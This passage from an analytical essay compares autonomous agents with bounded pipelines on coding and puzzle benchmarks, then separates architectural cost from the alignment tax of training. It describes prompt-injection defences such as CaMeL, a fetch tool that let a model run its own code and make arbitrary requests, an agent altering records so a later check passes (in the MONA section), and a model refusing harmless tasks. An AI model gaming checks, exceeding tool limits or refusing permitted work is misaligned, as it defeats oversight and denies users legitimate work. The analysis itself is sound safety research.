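Under this rule, a model that can only run calculations in a sealed environment counts as an agent, just like one that can send payments. The evaluator should therefore record separately whether the tools can only compute, can read outside information or can change something outside. This can be hard to judge, because a tool may allow more than its purpose suggests. Anthropic found in internal testing that a web page fetching tool that accepted any address let a model run its own code through public web services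 and make arbitrary requests. For the HLE runs, Anthropic restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

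## Whether stronger models widen or narrow the gap

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools add less to the scores of Anthropic's newer models than they did to those of its older ones. The trend seems to be the opposite in software repair, where agents often trail fixed pipelines on older models and lead on newer ones. A team choosing a design today would like to know which trend to expect from next year's model.

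The same simple mechanism can produce both. Suppose a bounded design makes one attempt at each task and succeeds on a share f. An agent with the same model makes the same first attempt, then looks at the result and carries on. It repairs a share r of the failed attempts and spoils a share b of the good ones, so its lead is

G = (1 − f)r − fb

A stronger model reads error messages better and makes fewer bad edits, which raises r, lowers b and widens the gap. But it also gets more tasks right in the first few steps, which raises f and leaves fewer failures to repair. If f goes from 50% to 60%, r has to rise by a quarter to keep the same number of repairs.

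In an invented example, a weak model with f at 40%, r at 5% and b at 20% scores 5 points lower as an agent than it does without agency. A better model, with 50%, 45% and 5%, scores 20 points higher as an agent. A very strong model, with 92%, 60% and 1%, gains only about 4 points, even though it is the best at repairing its mistakes. An evaluator would report that the gap widens with capability after testing the first two models, but that it narrows after testing the last two.

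### Six models in a pipeline and an agent

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the model, scores six models on SWE-bench Verified in both agent and pipeline harnesses. The last column gives the odds ratio, which is the agent's odds of success (successes per failure) divided by the pipeline's.

| Model | Agentless pipeline, one patch | Agent, one attempt | Agent's lead in points | Odds ratio |
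|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 14.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 19.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | 22.5 | 2.6 |

The agent's lead is largest for the three models that scored highest in the pipeline, and the correlation between pipeline score and lead is 0.79. With only six models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The lead is calculated partly from the pipeline score, so a separate measure of model strength is safer. The correlation between the lead and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the same report covers, is 0.69, which would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

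The pipeline was also weak, because it wrote a single patch with no tests or re-ranking. If choosing among 40 tested patches helped Kimi K2 as much as it helped Kimi-Dev (12.4 points), its pipeline would reach 64.2%, less than two points behind the agent's single attempt. But a fair comparison would also let the agent choose among several attempts. The agent resolved 71.6% that way, which would put it about seven points ahead.

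The Claude agent scores come from Anthropic's own tests, run in its own harness. The survey of agent design by Guo and colleagues lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 70.4% in OpenHands. Using the mini-SWE-agent score cuts the agent's lead over the pipeline from 22.5 points to 14.7, about the same as for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2. The table would still show agents doing much better with four of the models than with the other two, but no longer a steady rise. Moonshot also ran its own tests, with extended reasoning switched off, which may have held back a pipeline that depends on getting things right within one call.

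### Twelve models and three harnesses

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, tests many more combinations, running each of nine models with the Agentless pipeline and two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on the 500 Python issues in Verified and 1,632 new issues in seven other languages. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcomes*, list the same Python scores for those nine models and add three more models. They collected their data from public leaderboards and releases, so the match rules out a copying error but does not independently confirm the results. They also measured how often each agent's tool calls failed.

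| Model | Python: Agentless | Python: OpenHands | Other languages: Agentless | Other languages: OpenHands | Failed tool calls in OpenHands (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 52.2% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 39.0% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 27.8% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 37% |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.2% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 39% |
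| Doubao-1.5-pro | 26.2% | 8.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 41% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 46.4% | 20.4% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 26.0% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.8% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 54% |

The agent's advantage over the pipeline does not consistently grow with model strength. With GPT-4o the pipeline leads by 10.6 points, while with the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet the agent leads by 7.6. SWE-bench-Live found the same reversal between these two models. The other models don't follow this pattern. In the pipeline, o1 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in OpenHands it resolved less than a third as many issues, so the agent's lead differs by 40 points between the two.

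Across all twelve models in *Beyond Outcomes*, the agent's lead on Python correlates only weakly with the model's pipeline score (0.16) but has a strong negative correlation with its rate of failed tool calls (−0.80). Agents therefore did well with models that could use tools reliably, and that skill had little to do with how well the same models fixed bugs when a program led them through the steps. The failure rate doesn't only measure mistakes in tool use, because a test that correctly reports a bug can also count as a failed call.

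Some models barely used the loop. In SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 stopped after an average of nine steps and made a recorded edit in 31% of its Python runs. It resolved 4.2% of the issues, compared with 27.8% in OpenHands. *Multi-SWE-bench* also describes runs in which a model issued several valid actions in one turn, but the harness carried out only the last and submitted the work too early. A different harness might have reduced the agent's deficit without changing the model.

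The ranking of two agents can also reverse depending on the model. *SWE-Compass* (2025) ran five models in both Claude Code and SWE-agent. Two did better in Claude Code and three did better in SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, scored 21.9% in Claude Code and 27.2% in SWE-agent. A reversal between a pipeline and an agent is therefore weak evidence about autonomy unless it holds across several pipelines and several agents.

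ByteDance tested weakened versions of both designs. It dropped the pipeline's patch-selection stage, because running tests in eight languages would have taken too much work, and it stopped agents after 50 rounds, a limit many of them reached. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pipeline scored 8.4 points below its official Verified result and OpenHands scored 14.0 points below its own, which turned the agent's small lead into a small deficit. The pipeline's loss varied by model. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists the complete pipeline at 48.0% with o1 and 42.0% with DeepSeek-V3, almost the same as the reduced version. With DeepSeek-R1, it lists the complete pipeline at 49.2%, seven points above the reduced version.

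### Other languages and harder issues

Outside Python, OpenHands clearly led with the two Claude models, but Agentless led with the other seven, although its lead with o3-mini was only two issues out of 1,632. *Multi-SWE-bench* nevertheless concludes that the agents are better suited to new languages. OpenHands with a Claude model had the top score in TypeScript, Go, Rust and C++, which supports that conclusion. The best score for each design is useful to developers who can choose their model, but those who already have one need to compare the designs using that model's results.

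The paper also splits the issues by how long a human developer would need to fix them. On Python issues that take under 15 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 61.9% in the pipeline and 49.0% as an agent. On those that take over an hour, it resolved three of 45 in the pipeline and six as an agent. This fits the idea that feedback helps more on harder issues, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two designs tied at five of 45. In the other languages, every design resolved almost none of the hardest issues, so the test could not have detected an advantage for pipelines or agents.

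Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains from the agent loop came from editing. The pipeline found the right files more often than OpenHands did but turned fewer of those finds into working fixes. In the formula, the agent probably had a higher r, which outweighed the pipeline's better search.

### Capability and training change together

Newer models are stronger than older ones, but developers have also trained them more for agent loops. Kimi K2's developers trained it on a large collection of synthetic tool-use demonstrations and with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. If that training raised its agent score by ten points and its pipeline score by two, the gap would widen by eight points, even if the model had learned nothing else. None of these comparisons includes the cost of the training.

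Kimi-Dev shows that the gap can depend on training as well as capability, since reinforcement learning for its pipeline left the model worse in an agent harness until it had some agent training. The cleanest way to separate the two effects would be to give models of several sizes the same amount of pipeline training and agent training, then run each model in both designs.

The choice of test matters too. Moonshot was presenting a model it had built for agentic work, and it compared the agent with a pipeline that no longer had its selection stage, which a company selling a pipeline would have kept.

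### A workflow for every question

*OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also shows a reversal. It compares two methods for designing workflows automatically, using a mix of 120 programming, mathematics and question-answering problems. The older method, AFlow, searches for one workflow and applies it to every problem. The paper's own method, also called OOPMAS, has the model write a team of specialised agents and a program to coordinate them for each problem.

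With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and OOPMAS scored 51.0%, because the model often wrote programs that didn't work. With GPT-5.2, OOPMAS scored 92.4%, about 27 points higher than the fixed workflow. Cheng and colleagues conclude that dynamic generation overtakes fixed workflows as models improve.

With GPT-5, however, the lead was about 60 points (89.6% against 30.0%), and it more than halved with the stronger GPT-5.2. The lead was so large with GPT-5 because AFlow's search happened to select a programming workflow that scored 90% on programming questions and zero on the rest. A fixed workflow that first sorted the questions by subject, as the refund workflow sorts customers' messages, might have avoided this.

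Part of OOPMAS's lead may also come from retries, because it received a score for each program and rewrote the ones that failed, for up to five rounds. It is also only partly an autonomous agent, since the model writes a program in advance and that program decides the next step while it runs. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a weak model cannot design its own workflow than that a strong model needs an autonomous loop.

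### Results from 2026 models

Most newer studies compare an agent with a single model call. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gave models a sandboxed computer with internet access. Strong models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better with it in every subject tested, while the small Qwen3-4B did worse than when it answered directly. The sandbox also gave the models new information, so the gains are not all due to autonomy.

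*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles such as Sudoku. In a single call, the model had to write out every move at once. As an agent, it could make moves, use a checker to find which rule it had broken, and correct its mistakes. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single call. As agents, Opus 4.5 solved 3.3% and Opus 4.6 solved 30.0%. The newer model therefore did better only as an agent, as one would expect if r had risen and f had not.

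On the same 84 puzzles, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 28.6% in a single call and 33.3% as an agent, a gain of 4.8 points, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort went from 20.2% to 56.0%. The Opus result suggests that the gap narrows as a model does more of the search inside one call, but the GPT-5.2 result doesn't fit that pattern. Part of GPT-5.2's gain may come from timeouts, which ended 35% of its single calls on the full set before it could answer, although its agent runs also had many such failures. Waugh ran each test once, and only the agents had the checker. A workflow that ran the checker on each finished answer and sent back the errors might have achieved some of the same gain.

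In *CypherTurn* (2026), nearly every model scored lower with more autonomy. The test uses conversations in which each question to a database builds on the previous answer. In the guided version, the model sees the correct answers to all earlier questions. In the autonomous version, it has to rely on its own answers, find out how the database is organised and budget its actions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 64.7% to 40.2% and GPT-5.5 from 62.5% to 40.1%. The drop mainly measures how much a model's earlier mistakes hurt its later answers, because the guided version supplies a correct history that a real workflow would not have.

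Stronger models did recover from those mistakes more often. After a wrong answer in the autonomous version, Opus 4.7 got the next question right 29% of the time, and the small Llama-3.1-8B only 4%. That difference is still large after accounting for their overall accuracy. But a larger action budget nearly doubled Llama's score and barely helped the strongest models, which used only about two actions per question even when they could use ten.

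The idea that stronger models need fewer steps has less support. *Beyond Outcomes* tests 26 recent models in one harness on 480 professional tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 17 steps and scored 52%, compared with 21 steps and 35% for Opus 4.7. But Kimi K2.6 took 50 steps, up from 16 for K2.5, and scored 14 points higher. In *ClawForge* (2026), a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall at 45.3%, while GPT-5.4 scored 40.9% but used about half as many steps on the longest tasks. Some models seem to improve by taking fewer steps and others by taking more, and agents built on the second kind become more expensive to run as they improve.

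### Points, odds and ceilings

Even when the scores are certain, the trend can depend on the scale. GPT-5.2's puzzle results at three levels of reasoning effort show this.

| Effort | Single call | Agent | Agent's lead in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% | 16.0 | 2.2 |

As effort rises, the gap widens in percentage points but narrows in odds. These figures are rough because the single calls covered 300 puzzles and the agents 30. In *CypherTurn*, the comparison between models also depends on the measure. When working autonomously, Claude Opus 4.7 lost more percentage points than Llama-3.1-8B (24.5 against 15.4), but it kept more of its guided score (62% against 47%), and the two losses were nearly equal in odds. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead as an agent was larger on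 Python than on the other languages in percentage points (7.6 against 4.5) but smaller in odds (a ratio of 1.4 against 2.0).

Scores near 0% or 100% cause much of this, because they leave little room for a difference in points. Suppose an agent's time horizon is always four times a workflow's, and both follow METR's curve with the slope used earlier. On four-hour tasks, their success rates would change like this as the models improved:

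| Agent's horizon | Agent succeeds | Workflow succeeds | Lead in points | Share of the workflow's failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 10% | 15 | 17% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 36% | 28 | 43% |
| 64 hours | 90% | 75% | 15 | 61% |

The odds ratio is about 3 in every row. Depending on the measure, an evaluator could truthfully report that the gap had widened and then narrowed, stayed the same, or grown throughout. The gap also depends on the test's difficulty. When the agent's horizon reached 64 hours, an evaluator who switched to 32-hour tasks would again find a 28-point lead. If people give stronger models longer work, the gap on a fixed benchmark can close while the gap on the work they assign stays the same.

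The right scale depends on the decision. Percentage points suit a user with a fixed set of tasks, because the net value formula multiplies the success rate by the value of a result. At $200 a result, a 28-point lead is worth $56 a task and a 15-point lead is worth $30, before costs. The share of failures avoided is more informative when the main concern is the harm failures cause. Odds are useful for comparing generations of models because the limits of 0% and 100% distort them less, but they become unreliable when one design fails on only a few tasks. If an evaluator publishes each design's success rate and the number of tasks, readers can calculate all three measures.

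### The missing pipeline scores

The evidence on pipelines stops well before the current models. In the survey's table of Verified results, the last model with a score in the complete Agentless pipeline is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later entries, up to GPT-5.5 at 82.6%, are all agents. *Beyond Outcomes* includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than most of the others it tested in both designs. With that model, Agentless scored 49.0% and OpenHands 45.8%. The newest models in Moonshot's table date from mid-2025.

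Verified can no longer provide this missing evidence for the best models, because agents already resolve nearly all of its tasks. None of these studies saves the agent's first complete attempt and grades it separately, which would give f, r and b directly. *Termination Lag* did this for software repair agents but did not compare them with a pipeline.

No study here varies the strength of the model in a design where a person approves each step. A better model would propose fewer bad actions, so each approval would prevent less harm. It might also work faster, which would increase the person's share of the total time. Either change would raise the architectural cost of approval, even if the finished work were equally good in both designs. Better explanations from the model could lower that cost by shortening each review. Measuring this would require timing people as they review the work of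 several models, and these benchmarks involve no people.

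## How architectural cost differs from the alignment tax of training

Architectural cost is the performance lost by changing the harness around a model. Training the model itself to be safer or to follow people's wishes can also reduce performance, and researchers call that loss the alignment tax. The two are easy to confuse because people often accept both for the sake of safety, and a cautious product may have both.

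### Where the term comes from

According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the term comes from an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. A forum wiki entry, also called *alignment tax*, describes two responses: developers can pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

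In the broad sense of "alignment tax", architectural cost counts as one whenever someone picks a bounded design because it is easier to control. Most measurements use a narrower sense, which covers only the performance a model loses through alignment training.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, splits the cost further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is lost capability, a development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's first instruction-following model, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months at first and about three months once OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

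### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without a prompt of about 4,600 words. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of short programming tasks, small models did worse with the prompt, but the two largest did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not depend much on the model's size.

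A prompt is part of the harness, so this early measurement of an alignment tax left the weights alone. Askell and colleagues then trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a method they call context distillation. It minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is ordinary text and D_KL measures how much two sets of predictions differ. The new model p_θ learns to predict, without the prompt, what the original would have predicted with it. The prompted and distilled versions had a similar, small alignment tax on Lambada, and people preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time. Developers could therefore get nearly the same behaviour either way. The prompt took up well over half of the models' context window on every request, whereas distillation required a single training run.

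The best-known early performance losses came from training on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. The trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation.

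OpenAI's remedy was to mix in updates that made the original pretraining text more likely, so that the model kept practising its old skill. The results for the largest model show how uneven the repair was:

| Test | GPT-3 | Human-feedback training | The same, with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

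The remedy more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag but recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. Yet people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. DROP and similar tests consist of questions about a supplied passage, and only 2.6% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sampled were of that type. The tax was probably negative for most of OpenAI's customers at the time.

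### The safety tax on reasoning models

Researchers took up the question again when reasoning models appeared. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Each refusal followed a short fixed thought in one set of examples and long reasoning in the other, called SafeChain.

The short refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. This was below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary model from which s1.1 was built, so ten minutes of safety training had removed all the accuracy the model had gained by learning to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

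The trade-off was worse for another model, LIMO. After SafeChain training, its accuracy on the science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by only one point, perhaps because a related model had written the SafeChain examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data reduces accuracy less when it resembles the model's own writing.

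These losses are large, but the method was crude. The safety training included no reasoning problems, so it had nothing like OpenAI's remedy, and examples with a fixed short thought probably taught the model to stop reasoning. The losses don't show how much performance a developer would lose by training for safety and reasoning together.

Definitions of the safety tax differ on whether it is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes, which rules out by definition the gains that Askell and colleagues saw in large models. *SAVeR²* (2026), from November, instead takes the difference in reasoning performance J before and after training:

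Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. A tax exists only if Δ is negative, so a method can reduce the tax to zero. The paper's attempt to do this starts by teaching the model to reason about safety, selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other remedies, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. Huang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Training on their short refusals reduced harmful answers by about two points for each point of accuracy lost, while training on SafeChain reduced them by about four.

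### Comparing the two costs

| | Alignment tax of training | Architectural cost |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The harness |
| Who can change it | Usually the developer | Anyone who builds on the model |
| When the cost arises | Mostly once, in training | At each use |
| How to reverse it | Retrain, or go back to saved weights | Edit the harness |
| Where it shows | Mostly in benchmark scores | Largely in human time and delay |

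None of these contrasts is absolute. Training happens once, but if it makes a model less capable, the loss affects every task. Leike measures a performance tax by the extra computation needed at run time to recover the original score. If users always have to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If they need four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts it at 40%, although counting only the three extra answers gives 30%. Bounded designs also require one-off work, such as the weeks a programmer spends on a workflow.

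How hard it is to reverse training depends on who holds the weights. A company that rents a model can't retrain it, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends run-time protection for such companies. With an open model, reversal can be easy or even accidental. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the training that produced s1.1 had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, although it was meant only to improve reasoning.

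### Separating the costs with four measurements

An evaluator can separate the two costs by running an ordinary model and a safety-trained version of it in both harnesses. The table extends the invented example in which the agent was worth $130 a task and the bounded design $102.

| Net value per task | Autonomous agent | Bounded design | Architectural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $130 | $102 | $28 |
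| Safety-trained model | $123 | $100 | $23 |
| **Alignment tax** | **$7** | **$2** | |

Suppose safety training makes the model refuse some legitimate steps. When the model works alone, its success rate falls from 80% to 74%. This costs $12, but the expected loss from harmful errors also falls from $8 to $3, so the alignment tax is $7. In the bounded design, a person rephrases most of the refused requests, so the success rate falls only from 85% to 84% and the tax is $2. The $5 difference between the two taxes is the interaction between alignment tax and architectural cost. It equals the difference between the architectural costs measured with and without the safety training.

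Comparing only the ordinary agent with the safety-trained bounded design would show a gap of $30, but not how much of it comes from architecture and how much from training. If an evaluator changes the harness first, architecture accounts for $28 and training for $2. If the evaluator changes the model first, architecture accounts for $23 and training for $7. Both divisions are correct, so the evaluator should publish all four values.

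Detecting an interaction takes more tasks than detecting an architectural cost of the same size, because the estimate combines the noise of four measurements. If results are independent and have the variance assumed for the trial described earlier, detecting a $28 architectural cost takes about 170 tasks. Detecting a $28 interaction would take twice as many, and detecting a $5 interaction would take about 10,500. A small trial can therefore rule out a large interaction but can't reliably detect or rule out a modest one.

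Refusals create an interaction even if they are equally common in both harnesses. If the agent leads by 20 points on the tasks the model attempts, and the model refuses 30% of all tasks either way, the measured lead is 14 points.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is a harness change that researchers have measured fairly well. It protects agents against instructions that attackers hide in emails or web pages. One copy of the model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program of tool calls. A second copy reads the untrusted material but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a tool call that breaks a rule. The untrusted material can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

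CaMeL falls between a fixed workflow and an agent because the model writes the plan but cannot revise it. In the refund case, CaMeL could look up a second order only if the plan already had a branch for doing so.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that GPT-4o completed 83.0% of AgentDojo's 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks as an ordinary agent and 53.6% with CaMeL. They ran the ordinary agent themselves but took the CaMeL score from its developers because they could not fully reproduce it, so part of the 29-point gap may come from differences in the set-up. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

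Both scores come from runs without attacks, so they reflect the performance lost to the protection but not the attacks it prevents. If a finished task is worth $10, a 29-point loss costs $2.94 per task. If a successful attack does $1,000 of damage, CaMeL pays for itself if it prevents more than one successful attack per 340 tasks, ignoring the cost of the extra tokens.

The loss seems to be smaller with stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance questions, with several agents sharing the work and each running CaMeL. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points, which implies about 27 for the other three. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent returned readings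 for a nearby machine or a different period, and the program carried on as if they were correct.

In the same study, an evaluator could mistake an effect of training for an effect of the harness. On the paper's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Fable 5 completed 69.1% of tasks without CaMeL, fewer than the much older GPT-4.1 at 78.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. They count 52 refusals in 97 tasks, but that count cannot describe the same runs, because a 69.1% completion rate means 67 completed tasks and at most 30 refusals. They also report results without the refusals, which come closer to isolating the effect of architecture.

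Planning in advance is harder when the agent operates a screen, where a cookie notice or a failed click can interrupt any step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write fallbacks for such events. The model's programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran.

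They report that CaMeL keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This means it solved 62 of the 109 desktop tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. It solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt. Because the test used only tasks that the ordinary agent had solved, it counts all of CaMeL's losses but leaves out any tasks that only CaMeL could solve. On the other hand, the ordinary agent was limited to 15 steps, which probably lowered its score.

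The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small model, UI-TARS, but this compares three attempts with one. With one attempt per task, the ordinary agent solved 60 of 339 tasks and the CaMeL version solved 51. These figures don't isolate the architecture's effect either, because the CaMeL version used a separate and probably much stronger model to write its plans.

The screen version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also tried Fides, a design that calls the planner again before every action but hides the tools' results from it. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens and solved 20 of 60 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 25 for CaMeL. The five-task difference could be due to chance, but choosing one step at a time evidently helps little if the planner can't see the results.

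A complete plan might also save human time, because a person can approve it once before it runs, though nobody has timed people doing this. At the 500 lines an hour assumed earlier for reading code, a typical AgentDojo plan of 52 lines would take about six minutes to read. That would cost about $6 at $60 an hour, compared with $49 for the 14 separate approvals in the earlier example. A desktop plan averages 213 lines and would take about 26 minutes, which removes much of the saving.

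### MONA, a borderline case

*MONA* (2025) restricts how far ahead a model learns to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for all the rewards that follow it:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

With MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how much it helps the rest of the task:

rₜᴵ + rₜᴬ

Suppose a refund agent earns a reward for each case it closes. It might learn to alter an order record so that a later check passes. Ordinary training rewards the alteration when the case closes, but MONA rewards it only if the overseer approves of it, so the model has no reason to learn a scheme that the overseer can't follow.

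The same rule discards good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. A Go program trained this way would not learn a strange move that wins the game 50 turns later unless its overseer already understood why it was good. This is the main performance cost to look for, and it should shrink as overseers improve.

MONA changes the weights, so its performance cost is an alignment tax. But it restricts long-range planning, as bounded designs do through the harness. Its step-by-step approval resembles an approval design, except that the overseer spends time on each training step instead of each refund. A developer can still run the finished model as an autonomous agent. The four-way comparison would suit MONA well, because the trained model would probably lose a lot of performance in a long agent loop and almost none in a workflow where each call handles a single step.

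### Models never trained to act

Same-model comparisons cannot measure the performance cost of a model trained to be non-agentic. Comparing the proposed Scientist AI with a commercial agent would change both the model and the harness, as when comparing the $130 and $100 cells of the invented table. Testing an ordinary model in Scientist AI's harness would fill in one of the missing cells. The difference between the ordinary agent and this system would measure the effect of architecture, and the difference between this system and Scientist AI would measure the effect of training.

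The remaining case, Scientist AI used as an agent, is harder to measure. An evaluator could use the question-and-answer loop described earlier, but a low score might only mean that the loop was poor.

The training part of the cost could be large. LawZero says Scientist AI needs training data that separates facts from people's statements about them, and a training process that gives the model no feedback about the consequences of its outputs. The second requirement is stricter than MONA's, which lets a model learn from immediate rewards, and it would exclude much of the trial-and-error training used to build current agents.

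The total cost might not exceed the gap measured with today's models. Developers now train those models to work in agent loops, as with Kimi K2, so a bounded harness leaves some of that training unused. A model built for prediction from the start might do better in the same harness, as Kimi-Dev did after training on the steps of its pipeline.

LawZero has not published a figure for this gap. In late November 2026, its research page described the design and listed papers on the theory behind it and on whether language models can detect changes to their internal activity, but it included no comparison with an agent on the same tasks. LawZero could measure the cost of its planned guardrail for agents much sooner. The agent's weights would be the same with and without the guardrail, so the difference would be purely architectural. Suppose the guardrail wrongly stopped 5% of the tasks that would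 have succeeded without it, and each was worth $200. The loss would average $10 per task that would have succeeded. The net cost would also include the guardrail's computation and delay, minus the harm it prevented.
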